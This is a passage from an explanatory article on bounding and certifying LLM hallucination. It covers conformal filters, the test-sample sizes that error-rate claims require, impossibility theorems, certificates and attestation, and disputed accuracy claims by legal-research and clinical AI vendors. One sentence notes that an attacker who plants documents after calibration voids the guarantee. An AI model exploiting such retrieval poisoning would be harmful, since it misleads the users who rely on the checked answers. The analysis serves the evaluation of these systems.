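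Chen and colleagues then replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Reliability fell sharply because the scores did not separate false claims from true ones well enough. Adding false claims to the calibration data in the same proportion brought reliability back to the target but left many more answers empty. When the calibration data contained too few false claims, reliability stayed well below the target, and outside an experiment nobody knows the right proportion in advance.

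Retrieval does not invalidate the proof if the system searches the same way for labeled and new questions, because the search is then part of the process that produces the answers. But if an attacker plants documents after calibration, the new answers differ from the labeled ones and the guarantee no longer applies.

### When an empty answer counts as a success

An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success. A system can meet a high target mostly by returning empty answers. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found an extreme case with GPT-4o-mini, which searched Wikipedia up to three times for each question. With a 95% target on Natural Questions, 96.43% of outputs contained no unsupported claim, but only 9.70% contained any claims.

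The failures, which made up 3.57% of outputs, were all among those few answers, so about 37% of the answers with any content had an unsupported claim. (Rehman and Yeh report 28%, because they averaged the rates from 100 random splits of the data without weighting by the number of non-empty answers.) By the researchers' measure, raising the target from 80% to 95% increased the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported only from 70% to 72%, while the share of outputs with any content fell from 65% to 10%.

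Filtering worked better with a newer model. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), Rehman and Yeh had GPT-6 Luna decide whether to search again. The table gives the share of answers with at least one claim left after filtering, and the share of those answers that were fully supported, for the Natural Questions and TriviaQA question sets.

| Target | Natural Questions: not empty | Fully supported, if not empty | TriviaQA: not empty | Fully supported, if not empty |
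|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65% | 100% | 85% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% | 98% | 86% |
| 90% | 51% | 85% | 74% | 89% |
| 95% | 17% | 89% | 51% | 96% |

At the 95% target, the system returned nothing for five out of six questions in the Natural Questions dataset, and about one in nine of the remaining answers had an unsupported claim. Each dataset had only 60 questions, 30 of which were used for calibration each time. With 30 calibration examples, the 95% target already uses the highest threshold, and any target above about 96.8% would leave every answer empty.

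A developer who advertises a conformal guarantee should also report how many answers are empty. If at most 10% of all outputs contain an unsupported claim but half of all outputs are empty, up to 20% of the non-empty answers could contain one. A non-empty answer may still be useless, so Chen and colleagues also measure whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.

### What testing alone can show

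A developer can also leave the answers as they are and test the system. Suppose the system produces n independent answers and none contains an error. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Error rates that make this probability less than 5% are implausible, so the 95% confidence bound is the value of p that solves:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

If n trials produce no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without an error bound the rate at about 1%. A bound of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 trials without an error, or about 474,000 with one error. At five minutes per answer, checking 300,000 answers would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

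The trials have to be independent and resemble real use. Asking the same 100 questions 3,000 times each would reveal little about other questions. The bound applies only to the system the developer tested, so a new version of the model needs new trials.

The same rule shows another limit of conformal guarantees, which are averages over possible calibration sets as well as over questions. With 99 examples and α = 1%, the cutoff leaves no errors in the calibration answers, which is like completing 99 trials without an error. If many clinics each calibrated a filter this way, the error rates would average 1%, but about one filter in 20 would have an error rate above 3%. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, the measured rate varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, partly because each split had only 25 test answers.

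### What "factual" means

All these guarantees rely on labels to determine which claims are factual. Mohri and Hashimoto define correctness as entailment by a reference, which could be Wikipedia or everything that Google can find. In practice, they checked claims with Google and accepted those they labeled "factual" or "subjective". Their proof holds for any way of deciding entailment, including an automated fact-checker, even if the labels are wrong. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that their outputs are correct only according to the annotator's notion of truth.

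In several newer studies, language models produce the labels. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano and compared a sample of its labels with human ones. Rehman and Yeh had each model label the claims in its own answers. By those labels, 65% of unfiltered answers to Natural Questions were fully supported for both GPT-6 Luna and the much older Llama 3.1 8B. The matching figures don't show that the two models are equally reliable, because each may overlook different mistakes.

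Wrong labels weaken the guarantee. Let δ be the probability that a filtered answer contains an unsupported claim that the labelers would have accepted. The true failure rate can then be as high as α + δ, where α is the stated error rate. If α = 10% and δ = 5%, up to 15% of answers could contain an unsupported claim. More calibration examples do not reduce δ, since the same labelers would make the same mistakes on them.

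Test results have the same weakness. If labelers notice only a fifth of faulty answers, n trials with no reported errors bound the true error rate at about 15/n instead of 3/n. In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers, a typical first-round annotator found roughly a fifth of the errors. At that rate, 300,000 trials with no reported errors would establish a bound of only 1 in 20,000.

The labels also don't record where a claim came from, so a lucky guess counts as factual. They can depend on assumptions that the stated error rate doesn't reflect. If the clinic's staff treat the reaction table as complete when they label reports, they will count a report as a success even if it wrongly denies a reaction that is missing from the table. The clinic could still truthfully state a 10% error rate relative to its labels.

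## Impossibility theorems and their scope

A conformal filter can't guarantee zero errors without removing every claim from every answer. Several researchers have made the stronger claim that language models cannot avoid hallucination at all. Their theorems define hallucination in different ways. Most concern what a model writes across all prompts or on average, so they do not apply to checking one finished text.

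### A truth that defeats every model on a list

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) made the broadest claim, that hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) summarizes their definition of hallucination as inconsistency with a "ground truth" function f, which gives the correct answer to every prompt. Their reason is that no model can learn every f that a program could compute.

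The argument is a diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and the prompts as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. Then choose f so that it disagrees with each model on one prompt:

**f(qᵢ) ≠ Mᵢ(qᵢ)**

| | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | **yes** | no | no |
| M₂ | no | **no** | yes |
| M₃ | yes | yes | **yes** |
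| f | no | yes | no |

If a program can produce the list, and every model on it always gives an answer, then a program can also compute f. So there is a computable truth that every model on the list gets wrong at least once.

The argument doesn't show that facts about medicine or law resemble this f, which is constructed only to differ from the models' answers. For any particular computable truth, the program that computes it answers every prompt correctly, but that program isn't on the list. The theorem also sets no minimum error rate, since one wrong answer is enough to satisfy it. Karpowicz cites a 2025 proof by Suzuki and colleagues that hallucinations can become statistically negligible if the training data is good and plentiful enough. Because an answer has to match f, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever f contains a real answer.

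### Facts that appear once in training

Most language models give every string some positive probability, so they will occasionally produce a false one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate at which calibrated models hallucinate, even under ideal training conditions. Roughly, a model is calibrated if the probability it gives to a group of statements matches how often such statements occur in the language it learned from.

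Suppose the training text contains ten statements about birthdays: three about Ana, three about Ben, two about Chen, one about Dev and one about Eli. Two of the ten, or 20%, concern someone who appears only once. Alan Turing devised a method that uses this fraction to estimate the chance that the next statement will concern someone new, which here is about 20%.

A calibrated model should therefore spend about 20% of its birthday statements on people who were not in its training text. It knows nothing about their birthdays, so it picks the right date about once in 365 attempts. The share of its birthday statements that are false is then about:

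**0.2 × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%**

*Innovation* (2026) restates the assumptions behind the theorem. Facts must be sparse, so that false statements greatly outnumber true ones. They must also be regular, meaning that no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another or, in a weaker version, that these probabilities differ only by a limited factor. Birthdays fit both assumptions well, but sums do not, because a model that has learned to add can answer a question it has never seen. The basic bound also gives no guarantee when the training text is too large relative to the number of unseen statements, though a further assumption removes that limit.

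*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) presents a related result that doesn't involve calibration. For many collections of possible languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. For example, a system that repeats a few safe sentences avoids hallucination but leaves out other valid statements.

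### From judging statements to generating them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the calibration result to other kinds of error, to models that receive prompts, and to training text that includes "I don't know". The paper divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. For hallucinations, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

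They then turn the model into a judge. In a test they call Is-It-Valid, half the examples are valid texts from the training distribution and half are random errors. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Write err_iiv for the judge's error rate and δ for the model's miscalibration at that threshold. Then:

**err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ**

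The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the judge wrongly accepts some errors. Each one adds 1/(2|E|) to the judge's error rate, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, over twice as much. Below the threshold, the judge wrongly rejects some valid texts. A calibrated model gives the low-probability texts about the right total probability, but the valid ones among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest must go to errors.

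A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The version of the theorem with prompts divides the number of valid responses by the number of wrong dates, so its middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the judge errs 10% of the time and δ is 1%, the model's error rate must be at least 20% − 0.5% − 1%, or about 18.5%.

For random facts like these, Kalai and colleagues also prove a bound in terms of s, the share of training examples that contain a one-off fact. With N training examples, at least 99% of the time:

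**err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" summarizes its bound by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a model can be expected to make errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact bound is weaker, especially for small training sets. The table assumes s = 20% and perfect calibration.

| Training examples | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
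|---|---|
| 10,000 | none |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

Invented references are harder to explain this way. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, points out that books and articles usually appear many times in training text, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. The share of one-off facts should therefore be low, yet models have often invented references. The paper suggests that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles, and less reliable than a database. If so, better storage could prevent these errors, and the bound on one-off facts does not rule this out.

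### A database that says "I don't know"

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues also argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to be helpful and accurate. It describes a simple system that never hallucinates. The system uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer a fixed set of questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and do well-formed sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to anything else.

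This system does not contradict their bound, because it is badly calibrated. It never produces most of the sentences people write, so δ is large. The diagonal argument also has no practical implications for it, since "I don't know" is an error under that argument. The example assumes the database is right. The look-up systems in "Text built only from looked-up values" work the same way on a larger scale.

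Public accounts of this work conflict. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* calls the inevitability of hallucinations a misconception, because models can abstain when uncertain. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote all three papers, says, "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". The two statements are compatible if Vempala means base models, but the article doesn't say so. Further training can make a model less calibrated, and the *Nature* paper says a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated.

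How much a model abstains makes a large difference in practice. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers because it had learned to abstain, but it was still wrong on about 57% of the questions it answered.

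The researchers blame part of the problem on scoring. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores none. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only above 75% confidence. The researchers also had models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. With Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but also reduced correct answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

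### Competing components inside a model

Karpowicz's own theorem concerns how a model combines its knowledge. He pictures the model's internal parts, such as the attention heads that pass information between tokens, as bidders in an auction to influence the answer. An ideal answer would have four properties:

- The parts report what they know truthfully.
- The answer adds no confidence beyond what the parts supplied.
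- Every relevant part contributes.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

He proves that no way of combining the parts can guarantee all four when the parts compete over a fact they all hold. In this idealized auction, the result follows from the Green–Laffont theorem in economics, which limits how well a group can combine private information.

A second version treats the parts as forecasters and uses Jensen's inequality. Suppose one part gives the next token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.9, for an average of 0.7. If that token occurs, the standard penalty −ln p is 0.36 for the averaged forecast, which is lower than the 0.40 average of the two separate penalties. Karpowicz treats this kind of difference as confidence that did not come from the parts. In a third version, a similar gap appears when a transformer adds up the contributions of its parts.

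These gaps are very different from fabrication. Karpowicz states that he does not prove the output must be incorrect, and under his definition a correct answer can be a hallucination. In the transformer version, an analyst can change the size of the gap without changing the text, by dividing the model into parts differently, so the gap is not a property of the text.

Karpowicz's main example also allows an honest answer. In it, a model has information that two countries were negotiating and that one wanted a trade agreement, but it has no information about the outcome. The answer could give those two facts and say that the outcome is unknown. Karpowicz objects that users may find this irritating and unsatisfying compared with an invented agreement. That is a drawback, but the answer contains no fabricated claims. He offers toy examples and leaves experimental tests to later work.

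### Learning to detect hallucinations from examples

Limits on the model that writes a text do not automatically apply to the program that checks it. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a program could learn to detect hallucinations from examples.

The true statements form an unknown set K, which is one of a known list of candidate sets. The statements that a model can produce form a set G, and the model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. A detector receives the members of K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats. It can query whether a particular statement belongs to G or to any candidate set. After each example, it outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its verdicts are all correct from some point on.

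Suppose a clinic numbers its patients 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the only statements are of the form "There is a patient number n". The list of patients may be finite or, in an idealized case, infinite. A model that asserts this statement for every n hallucinates if the list is finite but not if it is infinite.

An opponent who chooses the examples can defeat any detector:

1. The opponent shows patient 1 repeatedly until the detector says that the model hallucinates.
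2. The opponent then shows patient 2 until the detector says so again, then patient 3, and so on.
3. If the detector fails to say so at some stage, the opponent stays at that number forever. The clinic's numbers really do stop there, so the detector never settles on the right answer.
4. If the detector says so at every stage, the opponent eventually shows every number. The model was right all along, and the detector has been wrong infinitely often.

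Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting hallucinations from correct examples is possible exactly when a program could identify K, the set of correct statements, from the same examples. E. Mark Gold studied that identification problem in 1967, and Dana Angluin later worked out which collections of sets allow it; few do. The main difficulty is that true examples cannot rule out a candidate set that contains all of K and more. A hallucination detector would solve this, because a program could treat each candidate as the output of a model and the detector would eventually flag those that go beyond K.

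(One of their illustrations is wrong. They say that detection is impossible if the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on. But the smallest number in K eventually appears among the examples, and it identifies the set.)

Labeled errors make detection possible. If every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label of true or false, a simple detector works for any such list of candidates. It reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a statement labeled "false" that the model would produce. If the clinic has 50 patients, the detector reports a hallucination when number 51 appears.

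Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The support is limited, because real feedback covers a small part of all possible statements and includes mistakes. They leave open how many labeled errors a detector needs and whether it would work if some labels were wrong. Their detector also gives no sign of when it has received enough examples. Until number 51 appears, it wrongly reports that the model does not hallucinate.

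The impossibility result does not extend to a single text, because it depends on a model having infinitely many possible outputs and a text contains a finite number of claims. A detector given only correct examples can judge a text with five claims by rejecting it until all five have appeared among the examples, then accepting it for good. This works because every true claim eventually appears and a false one never does. Until then, any rejection is provisional, since a missing claim might still appear. If the examples also include labeled errors, the detector can reject the text for good once one of its claims appears among them.

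### What undecidability covers

A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every case of it. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. According to Karpowicz, Banerjee and colleagues reduce the detection of a model's own hallucinations to this problem in a 2024 paper. They also appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model cannot verify its answers, because its training set is incomplete.

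Rice's theorem states that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behavior, unless all programs have that property or none do. "Never prints a false claim about the clinic" is a property that some programs have and others don't. For any program A, we can write a program B that runs A silently and then prints the false claim "The clinic enrolled 500 patients in 2024". B prints a false claim exactly when A stops, so a verifier that worked for every program would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

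Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and software engineers regularly write them. A language model with fixed limits on the length of its prompts and answers also has finitely many inputs and always stops. It could in principle be run on every input, but there are far too many to do this in practice. Rice's theorem applies even less to a finished text, which is a fixed string. A program can compare the number 120 in a sentence with the number 120 in a table without predicting what any other program will do.

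Gödel's theorem has a similarly narrow scope. It concerns statements that a consistent formal theory of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. A training set may well lack the clinic's enrollment figure, but this is an ordinary gap that a look-up can fill.

Undecidability can affect the check of a single text if the checker uses an expressive enough logic, such as first-order logic, which can express "for every patient" and "there is a patient", with any relations between them. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing each proved that no program can decide in every case whether a first-order claim follows from given premises. The problem is semi-decidable, which means that a program can search all possible proofs one by one and will find a proof if there is one, but the search may never end if the claim does not follow. A checker with a time limit will also abstain on some claims that do follow.

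More restricted logics avoid this problem. With only true-or-false variables, a program can try every combination, though the number of combinations doubles with each added variable. Other procedures can decide any statement about whole numbers that uses only addition and comparison. If a claim concerns every row of a finite table, a program can check the rows one at a time. These methods can decide the clinic report's claims about enrollment, and also the claim about reactions once someone supplies the premise that the table is complete.

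Karpowicz reaches a compatible conclusion about support. Whether a fixed body of evidence entails everything in an answer depends only on the evidence and the answer, and he proves that a program can decide this under certain conditions.

### Verifying the generator itself

Some researchers have tried to verify the process that generates text instead of its output. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses model checking, which explores every state that a system can reach. Its tool, LLMchecker, builds a tree of possible continuations from a short prompt. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, up to a maximum number of tokens, and combines all the others into a single dead end. A standard model checker then calculates the exact probability, within that tree, of reaching a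 text with a given property.

The largest test of LLMchecker used Mistral-7B and the prompt "The player won because". LLMchecker kept up to 15 tokens at each step, with a threshold of 80%, and looked five tokens ahead. Building and checking the resulting tree of 260,351 states took about 13.5 hours. In a nearly identical run, the probability that the text would lean toward male terms was 3.65%.

That figure is exact for the tree but only a lower bound for the model, because the dead ends could also lead to male terms. If each step keeps only 80% of the probability, about 33% remains after five tokens (0.8⁵), and the limit of 15 tokens can reduce this further. Another test looked ten tokens ahead with a threshold of 60%, which could leave as little as 0.6% of the probability. A result of zero therefore doesn't show that the model can never produce the text.

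The tree also grows quickly with length, and with three choices per token, a 100-token paragraph has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible versions. The results apply to one prompt at a time, and replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" changed the probabilities considerably.

Gross and colleagues tested for gendered terms, sentiment, readability and similarity to a copyrighted sentence, all of which a program can score from the text alone. To test for false or unsupported claims, LLMchecker would need a function that judges each continuation for them. Checking a finished text requires the same function, but LLMchecker would have to run it on hundreds of thousands of fragments instead of once.

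### Which results limit the check of one text

| Result | What it rules out | Does it limit the check of one given text? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument | A list of models that contains a perfect one for every computable truth | No |
| Calibration bound | A calibrated base model that rarely errs on random facts when many of them appear only once in training | No, but it suggests how many errors a checker may face |
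| Is-It-Valid bound | A calibrated base model that generates few errors but judges validity badly, when possible errors greatly outnumber valid texts | No |
| Karpowicz's theorem | Combining a model's parts with all four ideal properties when they compete over a shared fact | No |
| Detection from correct examples | A detector that eventually judges every model correctly, for most collections of possible truths | No, though a rejection may stay provisional |
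| Rice's theorem | A program that decides whether any given program ever makes a false claim | No |
| Undecidability of first-order logic | A checker that always reaches the right verdict on every first-order claim | Yes, unless the claims and records fit a restricted logic |

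## Certificates, attestation and advertised accuracy

Most of the impossibility theorems place no limit on checking a single text, so the clinic could check its report and publish the results. A certificate records what someone checked in a text, in enough detail for others to repeat the check. Companies more often advertise an error rate or describe a product as "hallucination-free", and customers usually can't check either claim.

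### A certificate for the clinic's report

Suppose the clinic publishes all five claims, including the ones it can't confirm, under the heading "Another strong year". An honest certificate might contain these fields, with invented details:

| Field | Entry | What a reader can re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A digital fingerprint of the exact wording | Whether the wording has changed |
| Records | The enrollment and reaction tables as of 3 March 2025, with a fingerprint of each | Whether the tables have changed, if the reader has access to them |
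| Claim extraction | The name and version of the model that split the text into five claims | Whether the list leaves anything out |
| Unchecked text | The heading "Another strong year" | Whether other wording also went unchecked |
| Formal readings | Formulas for three claims, none for the other two | Whether each formula matches its sentence |
| Checker | The version of Lean and the axioms it allowed | The proofs, by running Lean again |
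| Assumptions | A1, A2 and A3, below | Only what the clinic's evidence for them shows |

The three assumptions are:

- **A1.** The enrollment table has exactly one row for each patient, with the correct year.
- **A2.** The reaction table lists every serious reaction among these patients up to 3 March 2025. The head nurse vouches for this on the basis of an audit.
- **A3.** The program that copied values from the tables into the proofs worked correctly.

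The certificate also gives a verdict on each claim. N(y) is the number of patients who enrolled in year y. As before, E(x) means that x enrolled in 2024, and R(x) means that x had a serious reaction.

| Claim | Formal reading | Verdict | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 patients in 2024 | N(2024) = 120 | proved | A1, A3 |
| 18 more than in 2023 | N(2024) − N(2023) = 18 | proved | A1, A3 |
| No serious reactions | for every x, if E(x) then not R(x), up to 3 March 2025 | proved | A1, A2, A3 |
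| The director's remark | none | not in the records | |
| The referral rule as the cause | none | not checked | |

The formal readings can show problems that the verdicts don't show. The report's sentence about reactions has no end date, but the formula must include one, because a patient could have a reaction the day after the clinic copied the table. A reader who compares the sentence with the formula will see that the clinic proved slightly less than it wrote.

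Ren's system grades evidence as verified, supported, plausible or speculative, and no conclusion can have a higher grade than its weakest premise. If the clinic graded A2 as "supported", the claim about reactions could be no better than "supported", which could show readers that it is less certain than the enrollment figure.

The clinic could truthfully summarize the certificate as follows: "The first three claims follow from our tables of 3 March 2025 if assumptions A1 to A3 hold. We did not confirm the rest of the report." It could not say that the report contains no fabricated claims, because the certificate includes no log of how the model produced the report's claims.

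Anyone can compare the list of claims with the report. An auditor with access to the tables can also repeat the proofs without running the language model again, as with EG-VAR's saved proof files. The public can't see the tables because they contain medical records, so readers without access have to trust the clinic or the auditor, even for the count of 120.

### What cryptography adds

The fingerprints in the certificate are cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same code. If someone changes "18 more" to "80 more", the report no longer matches its hash. The clinic can also sign the certificate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Signing takes very little computing, and the main burden is keeping the key safe.

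If an outside party keeps a dated copy of the tables' hashes, the clinic can't secretly alter the tables later. However, a table that was already wrong on 3 March will still have a valid signature.

Content credentials are signed records of a file's history, such as which program created it and who edited it. The best-known standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and companies use it mainly for images and video. It is less useful for prose, because the credentials are attached to the file and are lost when someone pastes a sentence into an email. A publisher can also attach valid credentials to a false story.

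Secure hardware can provide evidence of which program produced an output. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor then signs a statement that identifies the program and its output, using a key that the manufacturer built in. If the clinic ran its checker this way, readers would know that it hadn't substituted a more lenient one. They would still have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody had broken the chip's protection. The clinic would need suitable processors, and any model it used would have to fit in the protected memory.

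Ren compares EG-VAR with two systems from 2025 that attest to how a program ran. Attestable Audits, by Schnabl and colleagues, uses secure hardware. Proofs of Autonomy, by Grigor and colleagues, uses web proofs, in which a second party helps manage an encrypted connection so the user can later prove what a website sent. Ren describes the remaining risk in both systems as "wrong-but-attested".

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A company could publish a hash of its model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and then prove that the model with those weights produced a particular text from a particular prompt. A customer would learn that the company had used the advertised model and not a cheaper one, while the weights stayed secret. The obstacle is that producing the proof takes far more computing than writing the text, because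 the proof has to account for billions of arithmetic operations, although checking it can be quick.

Proving a fact about the enrollment table would be more useful for the clinic and take less computation, since counting rows requires far less than running a language model. The clinic could publish a hash of the table and prove that the table has 120 rows for 2024 without revealing any patient's name. The public could then check the count, but not whether each row represents a real patient.

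None of these methods shows that a statement about the world is true. A proof of model execution doesn't rule out fabrication either. It can show that the model wrote "120" in response to the prompt, but the proof would be just as valid if the model had guessed, because a model that guesses is still running correctly.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate legal research in the United States. In late 2023, both introduced tools that use a language model to answer questions from documents in the company's database. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in its Westlaw tool, AI-Assisted Research.

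Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't later select the ones that made the tools look bad:

- 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation.
- 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
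- 22 contained a false premise.

The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim it was cited for. It counted as accurate if it was correct and had valid citations for its main points. Refusals and correct answers without citations for their main points counted as incomplete. A separate grader who hadn't seen the original grades assessed 48 answers and agreed with those grades on 85.4% of them.

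The last column of the table is calculated from the others. It leaves out incomplete answers because counting them would make an unresponsive tool look safer.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, if not incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | 19% | 50% |

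All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without access to a legal database. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers contain more claims, and a single false claim made the whole answer count as hallucinated.

Some of the errors were serious. Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. It also cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court decided.

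In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), LexisNexis explained its slogan about "hallucination-free" linked citations. Users can open and read a linked citation, and a missing link means that the company couldn't validate the citation against its own data. By that definition, a citation can be hallucination-free even if the case is irrelevant to the answer. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, the tool linked to a real case that another judge had decided. They point out that a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and still satisfy the slogan.

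### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, and the company objected that it wasn't meant for the study's questions. The researchers replied that the company had refused their requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the new result was worse for the company. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool hallucinated at double the rate of the LexisNexis tool.

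Thomson Reuters responded that it had measured about 90% accuracy in its own tests. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggested that the Stanford test included kinds of questions its customers rarely ask.

This could explain part of the difference, but trick questions are unlikely to be the reason, because accuracy was highest on the questions with false premises and hallucination rates were still high on general legal research. The reply also doesn't define accuracy precisely enough to compare the two figures. Even if 90% is right, a lawyer who asks ten questions a day would receive about one inaccurate answer daily, which is hard to describe as "nearly zero". The company warns users on the tool's homepage that it can produce inaccuracies.

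LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, but it did not give a number. It added that an improved version released in late April 2024 addressed many of the problems. The researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI on 22 April, so their results may not apply to the new version.

### Tests since then

No later test settles the dispute. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four other products, Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, on about 200 questions from law firms. When they answered, their accuracy scores were between 78% and 81%. Lawyers working without generative AI scored lower than all four, so a legal tool's error rate should also be compared with lawyers' error rates. The graders could give partial credit, so these scores can't be compared directly with the Stanford results.

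Vals AI tested only companies that agreed to take part, and let them withdraw before publication. The market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. If vendors with poor results are more likely to stay out, the published scores will be better than those of the market as a whole.

The tested products have since changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that LexisNexis released a newer tool, Protégé, in January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August. The survey *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change rapidly, and that each study is a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) still cites the finding from 2024 tests of errors in one in six queries as evidence that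 such systems are unreliable.

Newer tools have not ended the problem. In April 2026 a federal appeals court removed a lawyer from a case after he used CoCounsel to prepare two briefs. According to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* (2026), the briefs included quotations that appear in no legal authority. One case does not show how often this happens, but checking for exact text matches could have caught these quotations before filing.

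### A hallucination rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. Both limits equal 1 in 100,000, so a hospital would need the definitions of "critical" and "severe" to know how the two rates differ.

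In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces. His office had concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using its software. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces agreed either to explain clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them.

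Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also stressed that the agreement was not a financial settlement. The agreement lasts five years, though the state can end it after one year if the company asks. The matter ended without a trial, so no court decided whether the advertised rate was correct.

The requirement to explain the metrics matters because the same rate can describe very different products. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the rate of 1 in 100,000 is per summary, at most 54 of those summaries would contain a severe error, but if it is per claim and each summary has 40 claims, there could be 2,160 severe errors. It is similarly unclear what the percentage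 counts in Amazon's advertised "up to 99% accuracy".

Under the 3/n rule, supporting such a low rate would also require qualified reviewers to compare about 300,000 summaries with the patients' records and find no severe errors.

### Start-ups that promise proof

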